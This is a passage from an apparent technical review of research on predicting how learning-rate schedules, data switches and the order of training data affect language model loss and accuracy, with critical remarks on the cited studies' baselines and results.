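The formula was very accurate for models with 25, 100 and 400 million parameters. The researchers fitted it to three runs for each size, then predicted the curves for other schedules, including runs three times as long, with an average error of 0.004 to 0.005. They also used the formula to find a schedule that gave a lower final loss than the usual cosine schedule.

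Luo, Wen and colleagues assume that every batch is a fresh sample from the same stream of data. Their formula doesn't take the data at each step as input, so it gives two runs with the same learning rates the same prediction, whatever the order of their data. Simfluence does take the data as input, but not the learning rate.

Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, add one change of data to a formula of this type. They first predict the loss that the model would have had if it had stayed on the original corpus. To this they add a shift

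$$\Delta L = D\left[1 - (1 + E\,S)^{-r}\right]$$

where $S$ is the total learning rate since the switch, and $D$, $E$ and $r$ are fitted constants. A negative $D$ means that the new corpus lowers the loss being measured.

To test whether the timing of the switch mattered, they moved models from web text to a more specialised corpus at several points in training, with a constant learning rate. The resulting changes in loss, relative to staying on web text, were nearly the same at each point. If a switch at one checkpoint lowers the loss by 0.2 after 1,000 steps, a switch at a later checkpoint should also lower it by about 0.2. This is a useful baseline for claims about timing, because if models were especially sensitive at one stage, the change in loss there should differ from the others.

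But both losses are averages over whole corpora. An ability such as two-step arithmetic could depend strongly on when the switch happens without visibly affecting the average. The formula also handles only one switch, though it allows some of the old data to remain in the mix. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) covers a wider range of mixtures but assumes the mixture stays fixed throughout training.

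### Estimating a new order from one run

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, directly estimate the model that a different order would produce. Their method, FUT, starts with one reference run that passes through parameters $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots$ Let $u(\theta, B)$ be the update direction that the Adam optimizer would take from parameters $\theta$ on batch $B$. If the new order puts batch $B$ at step $t$, its parameters $\phi_t$ change by approximately

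$$\phi_{t+1} - \phi_t \approx -\eta\left[u(\theta_t, B) + u'(\theta_t, B)(\phi_t - \theta_t)\right]$$

The first term is the update that the batch would have caused in the reference run at that step. The second corrects for the distance between the two runs, using the derivative of the update. The approximation is again linear, and a second version of the method adds a nonlinear term.

The researchers trained a 636-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text split into 8 to 256 batches. They compared the predictions with real training in ten random orders, using perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. With 256 batches, the average error was 0.021 for the straight-line version and 0.037 for the version with the extra term.

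Their baseline was a random guess between the lowest and highest true perplexity, which had an error of 0.047. This baseline is weak because, if the true values are spread evenly over their range, always guessing the middle has an expected error a quarter smaller. Each version of FUT would beat the middle guess at only four of the six batch counts.

Yang and colleagues also used the method to search for good orders, then trained on the ones it selected. The selected orders did better than a random order at all six numbers of batches. With 256 batches, the better of the two selected orders had a perplexity of 1.318, compared with 1.370 for the random order. The method had predicted 1.346 for the selected order. This is some evidence that the method can pick useful orders, though in most cases random orders seem to have differed from one another by more than the gain. Perplexities this low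 are very unusual for Wikipedia text, since they imply that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.7.

The method needs a gradient for every batch at every checkpoint. The arithmetic model would require about 8.4 billion batch gradients, as many as in 91,553 complete training runs. The method is practical only for short runs, or if researchers group the data into a few large blocks.

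### Predicting an order effect in advance

The most direct test varies the types of data used in fine-tuning. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) generated eight types of question from neuroscience papers, including definitions, critiques of methods, and multi-step reasoning. They trained models on many mixtures of these types and estimated how much each type raised or lowered accuracy on each of the others. These estimates predicted the results of new mixtures with less than half the error of a rule that ignored the mixture.

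Siboni and Rostami then used the estimates to predict order effects. Because the estimates are added together, they give the same total for any order, as TracIn does. The researchers therefore added a rule that accuracy should be higher when the more helpful of two types comes last, by half the difference between their estimated effects. They recorded predictions for five pairs of question types before training. They used the same examples, number of steps and seed for both runs in each comparison, and repeated each comparison with three seeds.

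The prediction was right for one of the five pairs. Placing definitions after critiques raised accuracy on the multi-step questions by 9.6 percentage points in a 4-billion-parameter model, close to the predicted 8.3, and the result held at two other model sizes. For three other pairs, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. For the fifth, the order predicted to be better was 5.5 points worse.

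The predictions were therefore good for mixtures but not for order. The failure could come from the added rule as much as from the estimates, because the rule assumes that the last type of data always counts for more.

The researchers also repeated the successful comparison with a constant learning rate. The advantage of placing definitions last rose from 9.6 to 15.1 points, although the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. The reordering experiments would suggest such an increase. The rule gives 8.3 points for both schedules because it doesn't include the learning rate.
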